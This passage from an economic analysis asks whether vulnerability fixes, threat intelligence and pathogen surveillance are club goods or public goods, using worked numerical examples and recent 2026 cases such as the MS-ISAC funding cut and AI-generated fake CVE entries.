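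(1 − p)·b > p·((n − 1)·b + H), which simplifies to n < 1/p − H/b.

If b is $100,000, H is $6 million and p is 1 percent, the limit is 100 − 60 = 40 holders. The 20th holder adds an expected benefit of $99,000 and an expected cost of $79,000. For the 40th, both are $99,000, so there is no reason to add more. With 40 holders, the chance that at least one leaks is already 33 percent.

The limit is very sensitive to p, the chance of a leak. If p rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, the best size falls from 40 to 20. AI probably raises p, because a leak no longer has to include the technical details, and a careless remark to a colleague may be enough. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), who maintains a web library for the OCaml programming language, describes using AI agents to find a flaw in the library from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about.

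Some holders also add more value than others. A company that can block an attack before it reaches thousands of websites might be worth $5 million instead of $100,000, and would be well worth adding even as the 41st member. The handling of two PHP flaws in the fall of 2026 followed this logic. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as the security firm Wiz and the network company Cloudflare helped prepare protections before disclosure. A small web-hosting company had as much reason to want the warning, but it would have protected far fewer sites at a similar risk of a leak.

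The same case shows that others can find a secret flaw without a leak. A security company called Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and Wiz discovered both independently. If two friendly teams can find the same flaw, an attacker may find it too. Suppose the chance of an attacker finding it is 2 percent a week. A 90-day embargo then has a 23 percent chance of failing this way, and a 30-day embargo has about an 8 percent chance. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10 percent, those figures rise to 74 percent for 90 days and 36 percent for 30 days.

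Anthropic is shortening its embargoes from the current limit of 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that comes first. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows another 14 days if maintainers are making progress, and sets a target of seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Shorter embargoes make more sense when flaws are discovered faster, but faster discovery doesn't help maintainers fix them sooner. If the deadline passes without a fix, attackers can learn from the publication about a flaw that users can't yet repair.

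### When the fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix gives all defenders access to it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI helps them exploit that flaw sooner.

Madhavapeddy saw suspicious requests matching the flaw within minutes of publicly posting the proposed fix. Attackers constantly scan websites for common types of flaw, so the timing may have been a coincidence. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a more systematic test. It found that a freely downloadable model could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users received them. The model succeeded for six releases. Restricting access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber can't prevent this, because anyone can use the downloadable model without its maker's permission.

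*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who concludes that open-source projects need new ways to handle secret flaws. One option is to keep the fix private until a tested release is ready, so that users can install it as soon as attackers can read it. This is hard for projects that do all their work in public, and it requires trusting more people with the secret during testing. Automatic updates help shorten the remaining delay between release and installation.

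In January, Anthropic will cut its usual wait between releasing a patch and publishing the full technical details from 45 days to 30. The wait protects users who are slow to install the patch only to the extent that the details contain information attackers can't get from the patch itself. As models get better at reading patches, the wait will protect these users less.

A member of the embargo group may have protected its systems before the fix is released, while a hospital outside the group can only start work at the release, when attackers start too. The faster attackers can work out a flaw from its fix, the more a company should be willing to pay to be in the group.

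### Selling a head start

Three of the industry efforts that began in 2026, whose origins Poireault describes, could meet that demand. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May, backed by $5 billion. In June, Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched a coalition called Athena. The same month, the financial industry's open-source foundation, FINOS, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA).

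| | Organizer | Whom it mainly serves | What could reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Red Hat's business customers | Fixes that Red Hat also gives to the original projects |
| Athena | Chainguard | A coalition of companies | Flaw reports and fixes for shared projects |
| OSERA | FINOS | Financial institutions | Fixes for code that other industries also use |

Lightwell is the closest to an ordinary subscription. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it is meant to serve business customers who use at-risk package versions. Large companies often run old versions because upgrading could break other programs. A fix adapted to an old version is valuable to them and easy to sell, but it does little for someone running the current version.

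Athena starts from shared projects. Chainguard (2026) announced new members in July and calls the coalition an "orchestrated defense of open source software." The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that Athena used Mythos to confirm more than a dozen flaws in one project in six hours. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks with access to the strongest models had found flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Those banks already belonged to the club with AI access, but now also needed one that could help with fixes.

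OSERA could solve part of this problem by pooling the banks' money. Its members run much of the same software, and a fixed group that meets regularly can pressure a bank that doesn't contribute. But OSERA may favor code that matters to banks, as the theory of large beneficiaries predicts.

It is less clear how long members of each group will have a fix before everyone else. That delay largely determines whether selling early protection funds the public fix or replaces it.

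Take the earlier fix, which costs $500,000 and is worth $2,000 to each of 1,000 companies. Suppose 500 of them are customers of the seller, and each day without the fix costs a company $50 of that value. If the seller publishes the fix at once, customers have no reason to pay for a head start. If it makes non-customers wait 20 days, the head start is worth $1,000 to each customer, so the seller can collect $500,000, which just covers the cost. The other 500 companies get the fix late but still gain $1,000 each. Nobody else would have paid for the fix, so without the delay there would be none, and all 1,000 companies are better off.

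The seller could increase its earnings to $1 million by waiting 40 days, but the fix would then be worth nothing to the other companies. If a donor or a large user would have paid for immediate publication anyway, even the 20-day delay costs the outsiders $500,000 in total for no benefit. Early access works best for funding fixes that have no other sponsor, with a published limit on the delay.

The need for secrecy also limits this business. Customers who receive the corrected code can use it to work out the flaw. If 500 customers have it and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret, it is almost certain to get out. A seller can lower the risk by using its own servers to block attacks, so that customers never receive the code, but this protects only systems whose traffic passes through those servers. For most other fixes, the head start has to be short or go to few customers, which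 limits what the seller can earn.

Sharing fixes with the original project also saves sellers work. A company that keeps a fix private has to add it again each time the project releases a new version, and that work grows with every fix it keeps. The incentive to share is weakest for old versions that the project no longer supports, because no new release will come. Lightwell's customers may therefore pay for years of repairs to old software without adding much to the public supply of fixes.

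Akrites has promised to return its fixes to the original projects. Buyers could ask the other three for the same promise and a maximum delay. A bank that pays for early protection has little to lose from these terms, because publishing a fix after the bank has installed it also protects the bank's suppliers and customers. Companies outside the group would benefit most, but they have no say in the contract.

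## Is threat intelligence a club good or a public good?

A company that can't get early access to a fix may still receive a warning that attackers are using the flaw. Such warnings are part of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their tools and the traces they leave. Whether a warning is a club good or a public good seems to depend on who may read it, as with the one-page alert described earlier. But somebody has to produce the warning first, and it may lose value as more people act on it.

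### From raw logs to public warnings

Suppose an intruder gets into a bank's network and connects to a server abroad. The bank's computers log the connection along with millions of ordinary ones. An analyst or an AI system picks out the intruder's connection and extracts an indicator, such as the server's address, that other companies' software can look for. A security company may combine several indicators into a report on who the attackers are and what they want. A government agency may then warn the public.

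| Stage | Can the holder exclude others? | Does one user leave less for others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Yes, they are on the bank's own systems | No, but reading them takes analysts' time | Club good, usually with one member |
| Indicators | Yes, by contract, though copies spread easily | Partly, because attackers may notice | Club good that wears out |
| Analysts' reports | Yes, by subscription | No, but questions to the analysts take their time | Club good, often sold with a private one |
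| Public warnings | No | Hardly | Public good |

AI makes it easier to get from one stage to the next. A bank that could never read all its logs may now be able to search them every night. But easier analysis doesn't give the bank a reason to share what it finds, and the logs contain customer data that it may not be allowed to share.

### How a warning wears out

An attacker who learns that companies are blocking a server can switch to another one, which makes the old address useless to all defenders. Each company that blocks the address makes the switch a little more likely.

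Suppose blocking the server is worth $100 a day to each company. If no company blocks it, the attacker changes servers every ten days on average, a rate of 0.1 changes per day. Each company that blocks the server adds 0.001 to that rate, so if n companies block it, the indicator lasts 1/(0.1 + 0.001n) days on average.

| Companies using the indicator | Average life | Value to each | Total value |
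|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 days | $990 | $990 |
| 100 | 5 days | $500 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 22 hours | $91 | $90,909 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 hours | $10 | $99,010 |

Wider sharing always raises the total benefit in this example. If a group of 100 companies lets in another 900, the total nearly doubles, but the original 100's combined benefit falls from $50,000 to about $9,100, so they have a selfish reason to keep the indicator to themselves. The last 9,000 companies in the table add only about 90 cents each, so it isn't worth including them if installing the indicator costs more than that per company.

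If attackers use AI to change servers once a day without being noticed, keeping an indicator secret does less to preserve its value. The 100 companies would then get only $91 each. Letting in the other 900 would cost each of the 100 companies $41 but raise the total from about $9,100 to $50,000. Sharing indicators quickly and widely becomes more valuable when they won't last long anyway.

Spreading indicators also forces attackers to spend time and money on new servers, a benefit the table leaves out. How much they must spend depends on what the warning reveals. The security analyst David Bianco's "pyramid of pain" (2013) ranks indicators by how hard they are for attackers to replace, with addresses near the bottom and habitual methods of attack at the top. A warning that describes a method therefore stays useful longer after publication than a list of addresses does, and is a better candidate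 for a public good.

### Bono's model of shared signals

Dykstra and Yurcik point out that attackers can also see which techniques work across many organizations, while each defender sees only attacks on its own systems. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models a smaller version of this problem, in which one defender has to protect several attack surfaces (places where an intruder might get in, such as email, laptops or cloud accounts).

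The attacker chooses an amount of AI, a, and the defender chooses an amount d. On one surface, the chance of a breach is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI. h(a) starts at 1 and rises as the attacker uses more AI. δ(a) is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, which falls as the attacker learns to evade it. Bono calls this fall the adversarial discount. The last term, s, is the amount of useful information the defender's systems collect and process.

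To see which side gains more from AI, Bono divides the rise in the chance of a breach from a little more attacking AI by the fall from a little more defensive AI. With several equally exposed surfaces and no AI yet on either side, the ratio is

R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))]

- α is the strength of the attacker's first unit of AI.
- N is the number of surfaces the defender has to protect.
- ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how thinly extra surfaces spread the defender's capacity to process signals. If the same few analysts have to watch everything, ρ is close to 1. If an automated system can watch another surface at little cost, ρ is close to 0.
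- δ₀ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI before the attacker adapts to it.
- s is the defender's total signal, as above.
- γ also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a signal on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others.

A ratio below 1 favors the defender. If α is 0.5, δ₀·s is 1 and the defender has ten surfaces, the ratio depends on how much they share and how thinly the analysts are spread.

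| Sharing between surfaces (γ) | R₀ if ρ = 1 | R₀ if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 5 | 1.58 |
| Half (0.5) | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Full (1) | 0.5 | 0.16 |

If ρ is 1, each surface gets a tenth of the defender's capacity, and without sharing the attacker's next unit of AI matters five times as much as the defender's. With full sharing, each surface benefits from the whole capacity, so the attacker's next unit matters half as much as the defender's, however many surfaces there are. The defender breaks even when γ is about 0.44. If ρ is 0.5, γ only needs to be about 0.06, and if ρ is 0, the defender is ahead without any sharing. AI that reads logs cheaply makes signals easier to share, but it also lowers ρ, so it may make sharing less necessary.

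A favorable starting ratio may not last either, because the ratio rises as the defender invests. In Bono's example function, δ(a) = δ₀/(1 + βa), setting β = 0.5 means the attacker's first unit of AI would cut the defender's effectiveness by a third. With full sharing and ρ = 1, the ratio then starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 once d is 0.5. The investment still makes a breach less likely, but it also gives the attacker more defense to learn to evade, so the attacker's next unit of AI becomes more valuable than the defender's.

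Sharing also helps only against attacks that leave traces in more than one place. An intruder who uses a single stolen password may leave nothing to compare. Bono argues that good sharing can push attackers toward simpler methods like this, which do less damage but are harder to spot. In an attack through a software supplier, sharing can help the supplier's customers notice what the intruders do after the original compromise spreads to them, but it can't stop the spread.

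The N in the formula counts one defender's surfaces, not the number of organizations. A company that raises γ by connecting its own systems gets the benefit itself, so this kind of sharing is largely a private good. Bono also argues that companies invest too little in sharing with one another and, because defenses push attackers toward other targets, too much in protecting themselves. The argument about sharing is an analogy with the single-defender results, and Bono acknowledges that it isn't derived from a model with many organizations.

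Bono calls sharing between organizations a public good, but a security company that watches thousands of customers' networks can refuse to protect anyone else. That makes its knowledge a club good, which it can fund from fees. The market may still provide too little of it, because each company sees only its own customers and has little reason to show its data to competitors. In the paper's conclusion, Bono favors collecting signals on very large platforms. Microsoft runs one of the largest, and Bono has co-written Microsoft research on its AI security tools, so the paper's argument for large platforms deserves more scrutiny than its algebra.

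### What paid and free feeds contain

Studies of commercial intelligence support the idea that each seller sees only a small part of what attackers do. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared the size, overlap, speed and accuracy of 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files, some free and some paid. Most feeds had little in common, even when they were supposed to list the same kind of threat, and larger feeds weren't reliably better.

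*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared indicators from two leading vendors of expensive threat intelligence with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, an average of only 2.5 to 4 percent of the indicators matched. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it an average of a month after the other.

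Low overlap means a buyer of one feed misses most of what the other contains. If each vendor lists 1,000 indicators and 30 appear in both, a combined list has 1,970, and distributing it costs little more than distributing either one. But the vendors have no reason to combine their lists, because each would be giving away its product. This is the usual inefficiency of a club good. Another problem is that nobody knows how many indicators both vendors missed.

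Customers were less troubled by poor coverage than researchers had expected. In 14 interviews, security professionals mostly valued intelligence that saved their analysts' time, and they judged it informally rather than by measuring how many attacks it caught. A short, well-explained list can be more useful to a busy team than a complete one. Since AI can now sort long lists with little effort, coverage may matter more to buyers than it did in 2020.

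*Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps in free intelligence. It examined about 6 million items that ten public sources published in a standard format between 2014 and 2023. Over 90 percent of the items were malicious web addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. The web addresses usually appeared promptly, but only 0.09 percent of the indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect an attack. Free sources therefore supplied plenty of the intelligence that goes out of date fastest but few detection rules, which take an expert's time to write.

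### Why members of sharing groups hold back

Many companies exchange intelligence through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), nonprofit groups that usually serve one industry, such as banking, health care or technology. Security vendors have their own group, the Cyber Threat Alliance.

A member that discovers an attack gains nothing directly by telling the others. Suppose sharing a discovery costs a company $600 in staff time and is worth $40 to each of 99 other members. The total benefit is $3,960, but a selfish company won't spend the $600. If every member makes one discovery a month and the group expels those that never share, each member spends $600 a month and receives warnings worth $3,960. The threat of exclusion can therefore get members to contribute information as well as fees. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, requires its members to contribute. Such a rule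 is easier to enforce for quantity than for quality, so a member can comply by sharing indicators that everyone already has.

Legal risk can stop members from sharing even in a well-run exchange. If legal review raises the cost of sharing each discovery to $5,000, members do better to keep quiet. Companies may also worry that a warning will reveal a break-in and damage their reputation, or that it will help a rival. The worry about helping rivals is especially strong for security vendors, because they sell the intelligence they would be giving away.

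In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with the legal risk of sharing threat information and part of the risk to reputation, but it can't make companies want to help a competitor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies sharing information under the Act are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and that what they share is exempt from disclosure laws. They have to remove personal information first.

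### What happened when the law lapsed

As of early December 2026, the Act's protections are in force, but they expire on December 11 unless Congress renews them. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend them for ten years and the Senate version wouldn't, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long extension to come with limits on how officials deal with social media companies.

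Congress has let the Act lapse twice, for six weeks in the fall of 2025 and for a few days around the start of February 2026. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) quotes a senior CISA official who told reporters about a month into the first lapse that sharing was "holding steady". *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that sharing slowed but didn't collapse. It cites the security chief of the hospitals' group, Health-ISAC, who saw less willingness to share with the government, and a software industry official who said companies were involving lawyers more often.

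Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, hadn't seen "too much change" a year after the first lapse, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

These are impressions, but most come from people who want Congress to renew the Act and so had an incentive to describe serious damage. That makes a small short-term effect fairly believable. But companies may have kept sharing because they expected the law to return, so the small effect doesn't show that they could do without it. The first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, which could by itself explain why federal agencies shared less information.

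### A free feed that lost most of its users

Organizations have left the government's own exchange even though it offers legal protection and charges nothing. The exchange, CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program, sends indicators from one computer to another in real time. Joining is free, but participants have to sign an agreement and connect their systems. The following figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

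| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one security platform that joined that March and passed on its customers' data. The platform supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants. The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because a federal participant that had shared about 9 million items left. As the theory of public goods would predict, the program's output depends on one or two large contributors, which are free to leave.

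Some of the decline in participants probably reflects the quality of the feed, which DHS OIG (2022) found CISA had made limited progress in improving. Even a free feed can waste analysts' time with false alarms. The 10 private participants who answered the inspector general's questions in 2025 called the feed useful, but the inspector general had contacted 135, and those who found the feed useless had less reason to answer.

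The number of participants also understates how many companies the feed reaches. IT-ISAC, the technology companies' group, argues that one ISAC can pass the indicators on to its members, and that thousands of companies belong to ISACs. The program costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants. If it reached 5,000 companies, the cost would be $2,400 a year for each. Counting the companies that block something because of the feed would be more informative than either figure.

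### When towns had to pay

The Multi-State ISAC, or MS-ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, is the clearest test of who will pay for threat intelligence. It collects data from members' networks, warns the others about new attacks and recommends defenses. Membership was free for more than 20 years because the federal government paid, but the center now charges fees. In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half of the budget, and the remaining federal money ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

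It had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended and 5,618 about eight months later, a fall of 70 percent, Cybersecurity Dive reports. All 56 states and territories had belonged, but only 21 states and two territories remained. Fifteen of those states paid for the membership of every local government within their borders, and these local governments made up about half of the remaining members. By November, 16 states were paying for their local governments in this way.

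Members left for different reasons. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky decided membership wasn't worth the price. Some states had already set their budgets when the fees arrived. Many towns couldn't pay, and the center was giving free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets under $25 million.

The old membership figure exaggerates the loss, because a free service attracts members who hardly use it. When the center began removing governments that had neither paid nor canceled, it started with those that used few of its services. The center still collects data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, and reports only slight declines in both. Its operator, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, has an interest in saying that quality hasn't suffered, but if the declines really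 were slight, the governments that left had supplied little of the data.

If so, most of the damage falls on the governments that left, and much of it is avoidable. Sending an alert to another 13,000 towns would cost almost nothing, and the only harm to paying members would be the small risk that attackers notice. But if the center sent alerts to everyone for free, its members would have less reason to pay. It could compromise by publishing each alert a few days after members receive it, much as a seller of early fixes can limit its customers' head start.

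High fixed costs also raise the cost per member as a club shrinks. If $10 million was half the budget, the whole budget was about $20 million a year, or $1,080 for each of the original members. Split among 5,618 members, the same budget is about $3,560 each. Higher fees could then drive out more members and raise the average again. The center has avoided this so far by cutting staff, automating work and drawing on its parent organization. The parent spent about $1 million a month on the center in 2025 and hasn't said how long it will continue the subsidy.

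Membership in the center also brings private benefits. It includes services such as intrusion sensors, and insurers consider it when they set prices. Bundling private benefits with shared alerts can fund a non-rival good, but federal grant rules have restricted it. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred governments from using its cybersecurity grants for membership fees that bundle services, because it couldn't tell whether the price was reasonable. Governments could still buy the services individually, but that would have funded the private goods without the shared intelligence. The center's operator, the Center for Internet Security, has since announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the grants can pay for membership too.

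Some federal money may therefore return through the members, who can decide whether the center is worth paying for. This makes the center more accountable to its users than a direct grant would, but a town has to apply for and win a grant before it gets any warnings. Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring the direct funding instead.

### Catalogs that can't charge

The public lists of known software flaws are harder to turn into a club good. The CVE program gives each flaw an identifier, so a software maker, a security company and a hospital can tell that they are talking about the same one. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, adds details such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects. Anyone can use both for free.

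Charging for the identifiers would destroy much of their value, because they work only if everyone uses the same ones. If half the world's defenders left and started another numbering system, the catalog would also be less useful to the half that paid. The MS-ISAC, by contrast, can lose 70 percent of its members and still send good alerts to the rest.

Public funding has been unreliable, though. In April 2025 the government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE program, came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it for 11 months. Many large companies depend on the catalog and could have afforded to run it, but none had taken over its funding in advance. Each may have expected the government to step in. The program was still issuing identifiers in November 2026.

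By then it was issuing far more of them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 in mid-November, compared with about 40,000 in all of 2024. The finished entries are non-rival, but an hour that staff spend on one entry can't be spent on another. If NIST's staff could add details to 30,000 entries a year, they would cover three quarters of the 2024 total but less than a third of the 2026 total. NIST now adds details to only some entries. Daniel told Roll Call that this change and a drop in CISA alerts had both affected security, and attributed both to smaller budgets and staffs. Budget cuts seem to have done more visible harm to shared intelligence than the lapses in the law did.

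Some of the new entries are false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 flaws from one online repository and found that AI had invented 54. The invented flaws still reached the government's database, and one received the highest possible severity score. Fifty-four entries are a tiny share of 100,000, and nobody knows how many others are false. But each false entry can waste time at every organization that reads the catalog, including those whose AI coding tools act on entries automatically. Open-source maintainers who receive too many AI-generated reports face the same problem, but the catalog's mistakes spread to all its users.

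The agencies have begun to respond. In August, NIST asked the public how to adapt its database to flaws found by AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*), and in September CISA published a plan for better CVE data. AI could do much of the routine work, such as matching flaws to products and rejecting entries that refer to nonexistent code. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold its Gold Eagle program, but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

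Private companies such as VulnCheck already sell the details that NIST no longer adds to its free database. A bank can subscribe and hardly notice the gaps, while a small clinic has to work from a bare identifier and a short description. As the free database becomes less complete, a club good replaces part of a public good, and the organizations with the most influence over public budgets have less reason to complain.

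## Would anyone pay for biosurveillance without a government?

A warning about a new virus, like a warning about a new kind of computer attack, can help any number of people once somebody has paid to produce it. But it doesn't wear out in the same way, because a virus can't respond to the news. Sharing the warning widely can even make it more valuable, because everyone who avoids infection also protects other people. (Someone planning to release an engineered virus could still respond, for example by choosing one that the monitoring is likely to miss.)

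Biosurveillance means looking for signs of disease across a population. Private companies do much of the work in the US, but the government pays for most of it.

### From a swab to a warning

PCR tests, such as those used for COVID-19, look for particular pathogens, so they miss a virus that nobody has thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample in short fragments, which software compares with databases of known organisms. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) describes sequencing as more expensive and slower than PCR, usually taking at least several days, but able in theory to find an entirely new pathogen.

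AI could do much of the analysis. Simon Grimm, a doctor who works on early detection at the nonprofit SecureBio, gives an example in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Sequencing wastewater from aircraft produces billions of reads a day. A model trained on months of earlier samples picks out a few hundred unusual sequences. A second model predicts the shape of the protein each sequence codes for, and an AI agent runs further tests and dismisses most of the sequences. One matches no known pathogen, but its protein closely resembles the one influenza viruses use to infect cells. The agent passes it to a human expert, and health officials then decide whether to warn the public.

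| Part of the chain | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the holder exclude others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of sampling or sequencing | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Sequence data | No | Yes, until someone posts them | Club good, then public good |
| Software that flags odd sequences | No, apart from computing time | Yes, unless the maker publishes it | Club good or public good |
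| An expert's review | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| A public warning | No | No | Public good |
| A hospital patient's diagnosis | Yes, it takes a test and a doctor's time | Yes | Private good |

The results in the last two rows can come from the same machine and the same virus. A patient with pneumonia wants to know which drug to take, and the hospital can charge for finding out. News of a new virus in town is useful to everyone there, including people who never visit the hospital. A hospital can bill an insurer for a nurse's hour with a patient, but usually can't bill anyone for an hour spent searching its records for a new epidemic.

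AI mostly saves experts' time, so somebody still has to pay for the swabs and the sequencing. Suppose a system produces two billion reads a day and the first model wrongly flags one in ten million, or 200 a day. If the agent dismisses 99 percent of those, experts examine two a day instead of 200.

### Grimm's plan and its price

Grimm proposes that the US government spend up to $100 million a year on metagenomic surveillance and build the system over two to three years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would spend $80 million of it on three sources of samples.

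| Source | Cost | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travelers at 20 US airports | $44 million | Finds a new respiratory pathogen before it infects 0.015% of air travelers |
| Wastewater from aircraft at six airports | $10 million | Finds a different set of pathogens before they infect 0.04% of travelers |
| Samples from patients who tested negative for known pathogens | $26 million | Quickly finds diseases that soon make people ill |

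If infections doubled every three days, a system that found a virus when 0.015 percent of travelers had it would give about 18 days' notice before 1 percent did. The virus would take about four days to spread from 0.015 to 0.04 percent of travelers. These estimates rest on simulations and government cost figures, so an actual system could do worse.

The patient samples show how a private good can lower the cost of a public one. Patients or their insurers have already paid for a swab and a laboratory test, so the surveillance program only has to sequence the leftover sample. Wastewater testing may also be getting cheap. Adalja and colleagues report that a program in Houston can do metagenomic tests for as little as $500 each. At that price, testing twice a week would cost $52,000 a year for each sewer district, or $52 million for 1,000 districts.

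### Would a large beneficiary pay?

The benefits could be far larger than these costs. RAND estimated that the national wastewater network could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 a person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). The Milken Institute's *Two New Outbreaks, One Familiar Lesson* puts the chance of another pandemic on that scale at 27.5 percent over a decade, or about 3.2 percent a year. Together, these figures imply an expected benefit of about $47 a person each year. Health organizations have asked Congress for at least $120 million a year to run the network, or about 35 cents a person, so it would be worth its cost even if the estimated benefit were 100 times too high.

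Even a health insurer with ten million members probably wouldn't pay the $120 million alone. Its members' expected benefit would be about $470 million a year, so it would have to capture about a quarter of that to cover the cost. But most of the benefit is longer lives and uninterrupted work, which don't appear in an insurer's accounts. In 2020, several large US health insurers even made unusually high profits for a time because people postponed other treatment.

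An airline may prefer not to know. A test that finds a dangerous virus in one company's aircraft could send passengers to its competitors.

An investor has more reason to buy, because an early warning is worth money to someone who can bet on falling prices. In March 2020 Bill Ackman's fund made about $2.6 billion from a $27 million bet that the pandemic would hurt credit markets. If the chance of a pandemic is 3.2 percent each year, a system costing $80 million a year would have to earn about $2.5 billion per pandemic to pay for itself. But Ackman needed only public news, and an investor who owned a surveillance system would want to keep its findings secret until the bets were in place, which would delay the warning to the people at risk.

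### The earliest warning has no patient to bill

The type of sample affects both how early a warning comes and who might pay for it. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, uses a simulation to compare three systems based on metagenomic sequencing. The first sequences samples after people develop symptoms, and the second does so after wearable sensors show unusual changes in their bodies. The third samples the environment all the time, and does more sampling when there is news of an outbreak elsewhere.

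For a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, environmental sampling improved detection most, followed by wearables. Both had a smaller advantage over the symptom-based system when the disease was very contagious, when few people carried it without symptoms, or when people became infectious soon after catching it. Such a disease probably sends many people to the doctor before the other methods can give much extra warning.

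This ranking counts against a private market. People already pay for treatment when they feel ill and buy smartwatches for their own use, and surveillance can use the data from both. But a test of a whole city's sewage has no such customer. A college or jail has some reason to test its own sewage, since it can act on the result, but the American Jail Association was among the groups that asked Congress to fund the national network.

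The simulation represents something like a deployed military force, so its results may not apply to a city where few people share data from their watches. Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited trial, because nobody knows how well the sequencing would work in practice or exactly what it would cost.

### What companies have sold

COVID-19 created a large market for biosurveillance, but governments paid for much of it. Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran testing in schools and helped the CDC test travelers at airports, had about $334 million in biosecurity revenue in 2022. This revenue fell to about $108 million in 2023 and $53 million in 2024 as emergency testing programs ended.

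The company-run parts of the CDC's traveler and wastewater programs cost only $37 million a year combined, according to Grimm's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*. Companies can do the work, but these contracts aren't evidence that private customers want it. Grimm also describes a Defense Department project to look for engineered pathogens in the wastewater of military bases. The armed forces have a strong interest in protecting their own personnel, but they are spending taxpayers' money.

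The wastewater company Biobot ran one of the largest recent trials during the 2026 soccer World Cup. With researchers at Baylor College of Medicine, it sequenced 579 wastewater samples over ten weeks from 14 sites serving about 14 million people. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that the program found 133 virus species relevant to human health and no Ebola or similar viruses. In Houston, the amount of SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater closely followed emergency department visits.

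The program also found rubella at a single site. The amount stayed flat instead of rising or falling as it would in an outbreak, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratories. Biobot then learned that a facility in the area made rubella products. Sequencing can therefore find a virus that probably came from a laboratory, but Biobot had no validated wastewater PCR test to confirm the source. Its method also used a panel designed to capture more than 3,000 viruses, so it could miss a virus unlike any of them.

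### Could it work like weather forecasting?

Grimm accepts that companies have little commercial reason to produce and share sequencing data on a large scale, but expects them to do more with data that the government publishes. Grimm compares this to weather radar. The US government built the radars and opened the data to everyone, and companies and researchers then developed forecasting tools that the government couldn't have created alone. Similarly, a company could analyze published sequences without having to swab travelers at airports itself.

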